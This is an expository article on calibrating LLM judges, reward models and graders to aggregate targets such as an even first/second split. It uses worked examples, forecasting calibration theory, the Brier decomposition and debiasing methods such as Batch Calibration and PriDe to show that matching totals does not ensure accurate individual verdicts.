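# Calibrating evaluators in aggregate without checking individual verdicts

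## Evaluators, verdicts and aggregate targets

Aggregate calibration means adjusting an evaluator until its verdicts, taken together, match a chosen statistic. In most current work, the evaluator is a large language model that developers prompt to assess text from other models, a setup called LLM-as-a-judge. The same questions apply to human graders and to reward models, the networks that score another model's responses during training. For example, developers might adjust a judge until it chooses the first of two displayed answers exactly half the time, or until its scores on a five-point scale have the same distribution as human raters' scores. This takes little work because nobody has to find out which individual verdicts were right, but it also doesn't show whether any of them became more accurate.

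### Judges and the price of labels

A judge works in one of two formats. In direct scoring, it reads a question and one response and returns a number, often from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it reads a question and two responses and picks the better one or, in some versions, declares a tie. The formats are not interchangeable. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the same models in both formats on the same answers. Scores from the most coherent model, GPT-5-Chat, agreed with its own pairwise choices on 78% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, but on only 42% when all the answers came from one model.

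Teams use judges where labels are scarce. A label is a trusted human or reference answer to the question the judge has to settle. SAGE, a test suite built by Feng and colleagues, illustrates the difference in cost between judges and human experts. It has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question. The judge sees each pair in both orders, so it makes 19,500 judgments in all. A cheap commercial model does this in under an hour for less than $7. Human experts would need about 100 days and $82,000, by the paper's estimate. Labels are also noisy. When Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of a pair to different graduate students, the students' preferences differed on 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones. So "correct" usually means "in agreement with the label", and the label itself may have been a close decision.

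### One hundred comparisons

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, with a coin toss deciding which answer in each pair appears first. Each comparison is an *item*, and the judge's output on it is a *verdict*. The judge picks the first-shown answer 62 times. That 62% is a *marginal*, a statistic of all the verdicts pooled, and anyone can compute it from the verdicts alone. The first-shown answer is actually better in 50 of the pairs. That 50% is the *base rate*, a fact about the items that doesn't depend on the judge. The *target* is the value somebody wants the marginal to have. Here it is 50%, so aggregate calibration means moving the marginal from 62% to 50%.

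*Item-level accuracy*, the share of individual verdicts that agree with the labels, needs the inside of the table:

| | Judge picks first | Judge picks second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-shown answer is better | 44 | 6 | 50 |
| Second-shown answer is better | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The judge is right on 44 + 32 = 76 pairs. Someone without labels sees only the bottom row. To hit the target, twelve verdicts have to switch from "first" to "second". Accuracy rises to 88% if all twelve come from the 18 mistakes in the first column and falls to 64% if they all come from the 44 correct verdicts, but the marginal is 50% in both cases.

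### Position bias and the swap test

The surplus of first-place verdicts in the example points to *position bias*, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. The usual check is to show the judge every pair twice, the second time in reverse order. *Swap consistency* is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer both times. Reversing the order cannot change which text is better, so a verdict that flips must be wrong in at least one of the two presentations (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*). No labels are needed to detect such an error, but the flip does not show which verdict is wrong.

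The swap test and the marginal measure different things, and a little arithmetic makes the relation exact. Suppose the judge must always choose. A consistent pair then contributes one verdict for the first slot and one for the second, so it pulls the marginal toward neither. Only the flips matter. If F is the share of pairs on which the first slot wins twice and S the share on which the second slot wins twice, then over both orders

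share of verdicts for the first slot = 1/2 + (F − S)/2.

If an evaluator judges 100 pairs in both orders and prefers the same response each time in 70 of them, its swap consistency is 70%, however the other 30 pairs split between the two slots. If the first slot wins both times in 26 of those pairs and the second slot in 4, the first slot's marginal win rate is 61%. With a split of 15 and 15, that rate is exactly 50%.

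Zarei and colleagues found a case close to this balanced one when they had four judges compare news summaries of similar length. When the summaries came before the article, GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, chose the first slot twice on 11.3% of pairs and the second slot twice on 12.3%. By the formula, its marginal was 49.5%, half a point off target, even though nearly a quarter of its pairs flipped. DeepSeek-V3.1 was lopsided. With the article first, it chose the first slot twice on 52% of pairs and the second slot twice on 1%, and its preference reversed when the summaries came first. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article, so position bias depends on the prompt as well as the judge.

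Feng and colleagues measured how often verdicts flip in a preliminary check of three small models on 1,120 pairs. The inconsistency rates were 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. In the full SAGE test, the most consistent of thirteen judges, Gemini-2.5-Pro, was inconsistent on 7% of the easier pairs and 25% of the harder ones.

Results from 2026 widen the range of reported flip rates in both directions. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran swap tests on 17 judges. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on only about 2% of pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one answer is objectively correct, against 38% for the older GPT-4o-mini. The average over all 17 judges was 17% on JudgeBench and 10% on MT-Bench, whose labels record human preferences. Zarei and colleagues measured higher rates, from 24% to 53%,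 under forced choice. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports a mean swap error of 31.4% over eight judges for responses that contain advertising, with none below 24%. GPT-4o-mini reached 78.7% on one dataset of long texts in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026).

Some of this is randomness. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges changed roughly 3% to 8% of their verdicts when given the identical prompt again. Much of the rest comes from closely matched pairs. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had judges compare school texts that teachers had ranked for readability. When the order of the texts was reversed, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 96% of the pairs with the furthest-apart teacher ratings and on 66% of the pairs with the closest ratings.

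A consistent verdict can still be wrong. On JudgeBench, the four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) agreed with the reference answer on 60–69% of the pairs where the verdict did not flip and on 47–51% of those where it did. Flipped verdicts were therefore less accurate, but at least three in ten of the stable ones were also wrong. Across judges of very unequal strength, the more accurate judges do tend to flip less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.96 between flip rate and accuracy for eight judges on one benchmark.

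Brocai and Becker found a looser link using a different measure, how well a judge's pooled verdicts reproduce the human ranking. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on 22% of pairs, yet its ranking correlated with the teachers' at 0.68, against 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78%. Flips on close pairs do little damage to a ranking. How evenly a judge's flips were split between the slots was also a poor guide to the quality of its ranking. GPT-5.4-nano had the most even split of the six judges on these texts but ranked the texts worse than four of the others. The best ranking came from Gemma-3-12B, which gave 99% of its flips to the first slot. Six judges on one set of texts is a small sample, but it suggests that an even split is not a reliable sign of a good judge.

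### Four properties that share a name

A judge can be "calibrated" in at least four senses, which differ in how much one has to know about the items.

| Property | What has to match | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Matching marginal | The share or histogram of verdicts equals a target | None, once somebody has set the target |
| Correct average | The mean score or probability equals the true mean for the same items | The true total, or a labelled sample to estimate it |
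| Confidence calibration | Among verdicts given with probability p, a share p are correct | Labels on individual items, at each level of confidence |
| Calibration within groups | Confidence calibration holds inside every group of a chosen collection | Labels on individual items in each group |

Matching an evaluator's scores to an aggregate target makes them accurate in aggregate only if the target is accurate for the items being scored. When the target is an average, medical statisticians call this calibration-in-the-large. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) explains that they check it by comparing the average predicted risk with the observed rate of disease. This is still a weak requirement. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) gives the example of a corrector that replaces every score with the population mean, which makes the average perfect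 but removes every difference between items. Matching the whole histogram of human scores rules out this corrector, but the scores can still be assigned to the wrong items because a histogram does not record which item received which score.

Confidence calibration requires a judge that attaches a probability to each verdict. In the notation of *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, a risk score S for a yes-or-no outcome Y is calibrated if P[Y = 1 | S = r] = r for every r. For a pairwise judge, Y = 1 can mean that the first answer is better. If the judge in the running example gives 40 of its verdicts with 75% confidence, 30 of them should be right. Confidence calibration implies a correct average, but a correct average does not imply confidence calibration. Checking confidence calibration takes many labels. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum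 of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without for a precise calibration curve.

Even then, errors in one part of the data can cancel errors in another. Suppose that in 20 of those 40 verdicts the judge chose the longer answer and was right 12 times, and that in the other 20 it was right 18 times. The total is 30 out of 40, which matches the judge's stated confidence of 75%, but the judge is 15 points overconfident when it chooses the longer answer and 15 points underconfident when it chooses the shorter one. *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023) describes this cancellation as the weakness of ordinary calibration. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced the remedy, multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. It requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, including groups that overlap.

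*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies the idea to language-model judges. It defines a judge's bias on a group of pairs as the largest gap, across confidence bands, between the judge's average probability for the first answer and the rate at which humans preferred that answer. A group might contain pairs in which one answer is longer or comes from the judge's own model family. Measuring this bias requires many pairs with human labels, unlike the swap test, which reverses the answers in a single pair and needs no labels.

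None of the four properties guarantees that individual verdicts are accurate. A judge that reports a 50% probability on each of the 100 pairs has a correct average and perfect confidence calibration, but its verdicts are no more accurate than coin flips. Calibration within a group doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated on a group by giving every member the group's average, which disadvantages the members whose true probability is high.

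Accuracy does not guarantee calibration either. A judge that is right on all 100 pairs but always reports 60% confidence is badly calibrated. This matters for some uses. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of heart risk that are about equally good at distinguishing patients who develop disease from those who don't. One overestimates risk, and at the usual treatment threshold it selects 206 men per thousand for treatment, while the other selects 110.

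### Where a target comes from

If nobody has labelled the items, the target has to come from the symmetry of the test, past data, a distribution of human scores or a norm. Only symmetry follows from the design of the test.

When a coin toss decides the display order, the first answer shown has a probability of one half of being the better one in every pair that is not a tie, however good or bad the answers are. The split is even only in expectation. Across 100 such pairs, the number in which the first answer is better has a standard deviation of 5, so a flawless judge could easily pick the first answer 45 or 55 times, and forcing its share of first-answer picks to 50% would introduce errors. Showing each pair in both orders removes that variation. The argument fails if the order is not randomised. Norman and colleagues report that the standard loading script for RewardBench, a benchmark of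 preferred and rejected responses, puts every preferred response in slot A. A perfect judge would then choose A every time, and a 50% target would make half of its verdicts wrong.

Setting a target from past data assumes that the new items resemble the old ones, but base rates can change. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease that was developed on patients from 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease. When other researchers later tested the model on patients in Innsbruck, 44% had the disease. A target based on the earlier rate would have been 13 percentage points too low.

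A distribution of human scores is a more detailed kind of past data. It shows how often raters give a 2 or a 5, and it also reflects how harsh or lenient those raters are. Morandi names two conditions for score corrections learned from rated examples: the rated items must come from the same population as the items whose scores will be corrected, and neither the judge nor the raters may drift in the meantime. Calibrating a judge to a past distribution depends on much the same conditions, and the judge's operator cannot tell from the distribution alone when they fail.

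A norm sets the target by what ought to hold, for instance that essays from two schools should pass at the same rate, even though the true rates may differ. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are very well calibrated. But the sunny days in the first city had an 80% forecast of rain and those in the second had 20%, which breaks any rule that sunny days everywhere must get the same average forecast.

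## What a correct total says about individual verdicts

For verdicts with two options, a short calculation gives the full range of accuracies that a judge's marginal and the base rate allow.

### The limits on accuracy

Let t be the base rate and p the judge's marginal, here the share of pairs in which it picks the first-shown answer. Let a be the share of pairs in which the first answer is better and the judge also picks it. The judge is right on those pairs, and it is also right when it correctly picks the second answer, which happens in a share 1 − t − p + a. The sum is

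accuracy = 1 − t − p + 2a.

The overlap a cannot be larger than t or p. It cannot be negative either, and if t and p add up to more than 1, they must overlap by at least t + p − 1. Putting the largest and smallest possible overlaps into the formula gives

|t + p − 1| ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − |t − p|.

The judge that picked the first answer in 62 of 100 evenly split pairs has t = 0.5 and p = 0.62, so its accuracy must be between 12% and 88%. Its marginal is 12 points above the base rate, so we know, without checking any individual pair, that at least 12 of its 100 verdicts are wrong.

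A match gives no comparable assurance. If p = t, the upper limit rises to 100%, but the lower limit is |2t − 1|, which depends only on the items:

| Base rate and judge's marginal | Lowest possible accuracy | Expected accuracy of random picks at that rate | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 40% | 58% | 100% |
| 90% | 80% | 82% | 100% |

The 80% in the last row is less reassuring than it may look, because a judge can get almost the same result by ignoring the answers and picking "first" at random nine times out of ten. If it picked "first" every time, it would miss the target by ten points but be right 90% of the time, so a judge that misses its target can be more accurate than one that hits it.

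These limits assume a known base rate. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) examines what remains possible when only the judge's own counts are available. In its example, a classifier labels four items "a" and six "b". Zero to four of the "a" labels can be correct, and zero to six of the "b" labels, which makes 5 × 7 = 35 possible results, ranging from zero to ten correct labels overall. If four of the items are in fact "a", so that the classifier's total is correct, five results remain, with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 correct labels. The same ambiguity affects both fairness rules that require equal rates across groups and learning from label proportions, where developers train a model on group totals instead of labelled items.

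### Moving twenty verdicts

Another judge compares another 100 pairs, again with the better answer first in 50 of them. It is right on 45 of those 50 pairs but on only 25 of the 50 where the second answer is better. It therefore picks "first" 45 + 25 = 70 times and is 70% accurate. To reach an even split, 20 of the 70 "first" verdicts must change to "second".

| Which 20 verdicts change | Wrong before the change | Right before the change | Share of "first" afterwards | Accuracy afterwards |
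|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only errors | 20 | 0 | 50% | 90% |
| A random selection | about 7 | about 13 | 50% | about 64% |
| Only correct verdicts | 0 | 20 | 50% | 50% |

A correction raises accuracy only if more than half of the verdicts it flips were wrong, because flipping a correct verdict adds an error. The random selection does not meet this condition because 45 of the 70 "first" verdicts (64%) were already correct.

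The same failure occurs with any judge that does better than guessing when the base rate is 50%. Such a judge is right on more than half of its "first" verdicts and more than half of its "second" verdicts, so flipping verdicts at random to even out the split lowers its expected accuracy, however lopsided the split was.

To do better, a correction needs some sign of which verdicts are doubtful, such as the judge's confidence. A developer could flip the 20 "first" verdicts with the lowest confidence. This improves accuracy if most of those verdicts are wrong, but they may not be. Suppose a judge gives the first answer a 60% chance of being better in 70 pairs and a 27% chance in the other 30. Suppose also that these probabilities are accurate, so the first answer is better in 42 of the 70 pairs and 8 of the 30. The base rate is again 50%. By picking the likelier answer each time, the judge chooses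 "first" 70 times and gets 42 + 22 = 64 pairs right, and no other use of these probabilities would get more right on average. An even split would require flipping 20 verdicts that each have a 60% chance of being right, which would reduce the number of correct verdicts by four on average. The surplus of "first" verdicts proves that at least 20 verdicts are wrong, and 36 actually are, but the judge has no information that would separate them from the rest.

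### Shuffled scores

Scores have the same problem, since swapping the scores of two items leaves the histogram unchanged. Suppose human raters give five essays the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives the same essays 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The judge's mean, spread and histogram all match the human raters', but it has ranked the best essay last. If the judge instead assigns the five scores at random, the histogram still matches and the expected correlation with the human scores is zero.

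It's possible to say how much such a judge loses. When the judge's scores have the same mean and the same variance σ² as the human scores, and the correlation between the two is r, the mean squared error is

2σ²(1 − r).

For the five essays σ² is 2, so the reversed scores have an error of 8 and the randomly dealt scores have an expected error of 4. A judge that gives every essay a 3 has an error of only 2, though its histogram is a single bar. In general, a judge with a perfect histogram has a smaller squared error than one that always gives the average human score only if its correlation with the human scores is above 0.5.

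Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, distinguish three kinds of information in a classifier's scores: the yes-or-no decisions at a given cut-off, the size of the probabilities, and the order of the items by score. To check any of them, an evaluator has to compare each item's score with its label, which a histogram alone doesn't allow.

### Forecasts that match the climate

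Meteorologists faced this problem long before anyone used language models as judges. Taken together, a weather service's forecasts can perfectly match the climate (the overall distribution of the weather) even if its forecasts for particular days are poor.

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines this property formally. In the paper, a forecaster issues a whole probability distribution each day for a quantity such as wind speed or temperature. The forecaster has *marginal calibration* if the average of these distributions equals the long-run distribution of the observations. A second requirement, *probabilistic calibration*, is that observations fall below the forecast's 10th percentile 10% of the time, below its 20th percentile 20% of the time, and so on.

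Gneiting and his co-authors simulated 10,000 days to see what these checks can detect. For each day, they drew a number μ, representing the state of the atmosphere, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They then drew the observation from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues exactly that distribution. The "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues the distribution of all the observations pooled, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Two others know μ but make mistakes. The "unfocused" forecaster mixes the right distribution with one shifted a full unit up or down at random. "Hamill's" forecaster, named after the meteorologist who devised it, assigns each day's forecast to one of three students, one of whom forecasts too high, one too low and one too vaguely.

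| Forecaster | Marginally calibrated | Width of 90% interval | Average error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Yes | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | No | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | No | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | Yes | 4.65 | 0.78 |

The last column is the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the distance between the forecast distribution and the value that occurred. The climatological forecaster has the worst score of the four, although it passes the marginal test and the two flawed forecasters with better scores fail it. The percentile check didn't reveal the difference either, because all four forecasters looked almost perfect on it. The climatological forecaster's 90% intervals contained 90.7% of the observations, compared with 90.0% for the ideal forecaster's.

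The missing quality is *sharpness*, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. Gneiting and colleagues recommend looking for the sharpest of the calibrated forecasts. For a judge, sharpness roughly means giving firm and varied verdicts instead of repeating the average.

Even a sharp forecaster with a matched marginal can get individual forecasts wrong. The paper's "sign-biased" forecaster centres its forecast on −μ instead of μ, which makes it the continuous version of the judge that scored the five essays in reverse. Positive and negative values of μ are equally common, so its average forecast still matches the climate, and each forecast is exactly as sharp as the ideal one. Yet its average error under the paper's scoring formula is about 1.39, far worse than the climatological forecaster's.

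### Calibration without knowledge of the weather

A forecaster can also achieve confidence calibration without knowing anything about particular days. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, points out that quoting the long-run frequency of rain every day is enough.

His example of a learning forecaster shows how much a calibration test can miss. The forecaster assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, whatever happened the day before. After r rainy days out of n, the next forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2). If the overall frequency of rain settles, the forecasts settle at the same value and the forecaster is calibrated, even if rain comes in long spells that the forecaster has not noticed. Checking only the days that follow a rainy day would expose the error, since it rains on more of those days than the forecasts imply.

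Dawid's main theorem says that if a forecaster's probabilities obey the laws of probability, the forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. This holds for any selection of days that uses only information from before the outcome. Dawid regarded this as a difficulty for the theory, because real forecasters are often badly calibrated and a sensible one would allow for that possibility. A judge's calibration therefore has to be checked against outcomes, because probabilities that obey the laws of probability are no evidence of it.

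Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no forecaster of the kind Dawid described can be calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. Any fixed forecasting rule fails against an opponent who knows the rule and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, because every low forecast is then followed by rain and every high one by a dry day.

Randomness defeats this opponent. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treated forecasting as a game in which Nature picks the weather and the forecaster picks a method. They proved that a forecaster who may randomise can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever Nature does. In a later review, *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice* (2011), they give a short proof of a slightly weaker version, which goes as follows:

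1. Restrict the forecasts to a grid: 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1.
2. Suppose that Nature announces how it will randomise the weather. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest point on the grid. Over a long enough period, the expected calibration error, measured as an average of squared gaps, is at most 1/k.
3. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy that Nature might announce. By the minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, there must be one randomised method that does equally well when Nature announces nothing.

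The resulting method uses no meteorology. According to the 2011 review, the calibration test cannot distinguish a forecaster who uses this method from one who knows the process behind the weather. The method needs each day's outcome before the next forecast, so it cannot calibrate a judge without labels. It matters here because confidence calibration is a stronger property than a matching total, and a forecaster can achieve even calibration without any insight into the items.

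Other kinds of test have the same problem as calibration tests. Foster and Vohra's review describes a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about any test that reaches a decision after a finite number of days and is very likely to pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. For each such test, some randomised method with no knowledge of the process can pass with the same high probability. In practice, that method may need an enormous amount of computation. Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a fast test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently, which computer scientists think is probably impossible.

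Failing a calibration test is more informative than passing one. The review quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on political and economic pundits between 1985 and 2005. The optimists gave their rosy scenarios a probability of 65%, but only 15% came true. The pessimists gave their bleak scenarios 70%, but only 12% came true. These gaps prove that the forecasts were wrong, whereas good calibration would not have shown whether the pundits knew anything.

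### Splitting the error into three parts

A measure for comparing forecasters should reward knowledge as well as calibration. A common choice is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate it with weather that alternates between rain and no rain. One forecaster says 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25. A forecaster who says 75% on the rainy days and 25% on the dry ones is not calibrated but scores 0.0625, a quarter of the score of the forecaster who always says 50%.

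In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula that explains such results. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, and let w be the share of forecasts in a group, f the stated probability, o the rate at which the event happened in that group, and b the overall base rate. Then

Brier score = Σ w(f − o)² − Σ w(o − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first sum, *reliability*, measures miscalibration, so lower values are better despite the name. The second sum, *resolution*, is large when the groups have very different outcomes. It has a minus sign because higher resolution is better. The last term, *uncertainty*, depends only on the events.

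Suppose the judge with 70 "first" verdicts always states 90% confidence in its choice, so it gives the first answer a 90% chance in 70 pairs and a 10% chance in the other 30.

| Stated chance that the first answer is better | Pairs | First answer actually better | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 | 45 | 64.3% |
| 10% | 30 | 5 | 16.7% |

The three parts are:

- Reliability: 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.643)² + 0.3 × (0.1 − 0.167)² = 0.048
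- Resolution: 0.7 × (0.643 − 0.5)² + 0.3 × (0.167 − 0.5)² = 0.048
- Uncertainty: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The Brier score is 0.048 − 0.048 + 0.25 = 0.25, which is what the judge would have scored by saying 50% for every pair. The information in its verdicts improves the score by 0.048, but its overconfidence worsens it by the same amount.

With labels, a developer can correct the overconfidence by replacing 90% with 64.3% and 10% with 16.7%. Reliability becomes zero, the Brier score falls to 0.202, and the average stated probability moves from 66% to the base rate of 50%. But no verdict changes. The judge still picks the first answer in the same 70 pairs and is still right on 70 of the 100.

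The formula predicts this, because relabelling the groups doesn't change which items are in them. Zhu and Ebert explain in a note for weather forecasters that statistical correction can always enforce reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* expresses both terms as differences between scores. Reliability is the improvement from recalibrating the forecasts, here 0.250 − 0.202. Resolution is the advantage of the recalibrated forecasts over always forecasting the base rate, which in this example is also 0.250 − 0.202.

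Foster and Hart therefore recommend testing expertise by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone. They also show that a forecaster can gain calibration without losing expertise. The simplest method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by as much as correcting the forecasts in hindsight would have. Like the Foster–Vohra method, this method requires seeing the outcomes.

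Flipping verdicts, unlike relabelling them, moves items between the groups, so it can raise or lower resolution. This judge's resolution is 0.048 before the correction to an even split. It rises to 0.16 if all 20 flipped verdicts were errors, falls to about 0.02 if the 20 were chosen at random, and falls to zero if all 20 were correct. In the last case, the first answer is better in half of the pairs with a "first" verdict and half of those with a "second" verdict, so the verdicts no longer carry information about which answer is better.

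Which of two calibrated judges has the better resolution can depend on the scoring rule, even if their verdicts stay the same. The Brier score is one of many *proper* scoring rules, under which a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by stating the true probabilities. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that a forecaster whose calibration error vanishes under the Brier score also has a vanishing calibration error under every other bounded proper rule. Comparisons of resolution don't carry over in the same way. The paper constructs two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts in which one does at least as well as the other by the Brier score but worse by another proper rule.

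## Removing a preference for the first or second answer

A developer correcting a judge that favours the first or second answer has to decide which verdicts to change, and most methods use the judge's own probabilities to do this. A language model that has to reply "A" or "B" computes a probability for each letter before writing one. Let p be the probability of the first answer's letter divided by the sum of the two probabilities. An uncorrected judge picks the first answer whenever p is above 50%.

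Between 2021 and 2024, researchers proposed several ways to move that cut-off without labels. They tested these methods on models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the accuracy figures are mostly of historical interest. The methods' assumptions matter more, because work from 2026 still relies on some of them.

### Dividing by a prior

The oldest of these methods treat the judge's probability as the product of a fixed leaning towards one letter and a response to the text. In terms of odds, meaning p divided by 1 − p,

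observed odds = odds from the leaning × odds from the content.

Researchers call the model's preference for the first or second answer a *prior*, because the model would have it before reading anything. Dividing the observed odds by the prior odds leaves the part that depends on the content.

Contextual Calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, estimates the prior by replacing the text in the prompt with "N/A". Suppose a judge then gives the first slot 70%, and gives the first answer in a real pair 65%. Dividing the pair's odds (65/35 = 1.86) by the prior's odds (70/30 = 2.33) gives 0.80, which is a probability of 44%, so the verdict switches to the second answer. This is equivalent to raising the cut-off for the first answer from 50% to 70%.

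This works only if "N/A" carries no content. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) points to tasks where it does carry some. In QNLI, for example, a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Putting "N/A" in both places makes the two texts match, which pushes the model towards "yes". Dividing by that leaning distorts the model's predictions on real examples. On this task, Contextual Calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9%.

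Batch Calibration, the alternative that Zhou and colleagues propose, estimates the prior from the real items. It averages the model's log-probabilities for each answer over a batch of unlabelled items and subtracts the averages. With two possible answers, this comes to

corrected log-odds = log-odds for the item − mean log-odds over the batch,

and the judge picks the first answer if the result is positive. About ten unlabelled items were enough for strong performance. Over 13 language tasks, with one worked example per class in the prompt, average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 74.4% for PaLM 2-S and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger PaLM 2-L.

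### When the true labels are unbalanced

Subtracting the batch average treats the whole average as bias. That is right only if the content of the items favours neither answer overall.

Suppose a judge with no position bias compares ten pairs, and the first answer is better in eight of them. The judge's log-odds for the first answer are 2 in three of those eight pairs, 1.5 in two and 0.5 in three, and −1 in both pairs where the second answer is better. All ten verdicts are right. The average is 0.85, so Batch Calibration lowers every value by 0.85. The three pairs at 0.5 drop to −0.35, which switches their verdicts to the second answer. The judge now splits its verdicts five to five and is right on seven pairs.

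The published results contain losses of this kind. When the prompt contained no worked examples, Batch Calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S on four of the 13 tasks by more than two points:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CB (does one text imply another?) | 85.7% | 67.9% |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 69.1% | 65.0% |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 60.2% | 56.2% |
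| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.5% | 84.0% |

Unbalanced labels could explain these losses, but Zhou and colleagues don't report the label shares or attribute the losses to imbalance. CB also has only 56 test items, so its fall of 18 points amounts to ten answers in a single run.

Imbalance alone doesn't determine whether calibration helps. On the same 56 CB items, Batch Calibration raised PaLM 2-S from 45.7% to 78.2% when the prompt included one worked example per class. A batch average mixes the model's bias with any real imbalance in the items, so removing it can help a great deal if the bias is large and do harm if the bias is small.

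A developer with labels can choose how much of the correction to apply. Zhou and colleagues multiply the batch average by a strength γ before subtracting it, so that γ = 0 means no correction and γ = 1 means the full one. They choose the γ that gives the best accuracy on 128 labelled examples per class. In a comparison with one worked example per class, using this γ instead of the full correction raised accuracy from 75.0% to 83.9% on CB and from 68.6% to 74.3% on MRPC, but by only one point on average over all 13 tasks.

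Balanced labels don't guarantee that calibration will work either. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, applied both Contextual and Batch Calibration to a model that looks for anomalies in computer logs. Half of the incidents in their benchmark were anomalous, yet neither method consistently improved the balance of the model's predictions. One possible reason is that log-odds can average to zero without the verdicts splitting evenly. For example, log-odds of 4, −1, −1, −1 and −1 average to zero, but four of the five verdicts go the same way. Neither of these two papers tests the balance assumption directly, which would require keeping the model fixed and varying the share of each label.

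A developer can make the assumption of balance true for the order of two answers by tossing a coin to decide which comes first in each pair, but a coin toss can't balance labels such as "pass" and "fail". Balance also matters for ZEPO, a method that chooses a judge's instructions by how evenly the judge's verdicts split.

### Measuring the prior by swapping

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, drop the assumption of balanced labels. Their method, PriDe, shows the model the same question several times with the options in different positions. For a pair of answers x and y, let B be the odds from the judge's leaning towards the first slot, and let Q be the odds with which the content favours x. Then

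- odds for the first slot when x comes first = B × Q
- odds for the first slot when y comes first = B / Q

Multiplying the two lines gives B², and dividing the first by the second gives Q². Suppose the judge gives the first answer a probability of 90% when x comes first and 80% when y comes first. The odds are 9 and 4, so B = √36 = 6 and Q = √(9/4) = 1.5. The position preference alone would give whichever answer comes first a probability of 86%, while the content alone would give x 60%.

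The calculation needs no labels for the better answer, because swapping the two answers separates the judge's preference for a position from its preference for a text. Without labels, the calculation can show which answer the judge would prefer if order did not matter, but not which answer is better.

PriDe does this for a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and averages the resulting priors. It runs each remaining question once and divides the option probabilities by that average. With four options per question, this takes 1.15 times as many queries as running every question once.

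The savings depend on the leaning being similar for all items. If B is the same for every pair, the judge's verdict flips only where Q lies between 1/B and B, meaning the judge sees little difference between the answers. This fits Brocai and Becker's finding that flips concentrate on closely matched texts. But B can change with the prompt. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1's preferred slot depended on where Zarei and colleagues placed the article, so a prior estimated from one layout would have worsened the bias in the other. Zheng and colleagues found that priors carried over reasonably well between subject areas, though accuracy fell slightly when the areas were very different.

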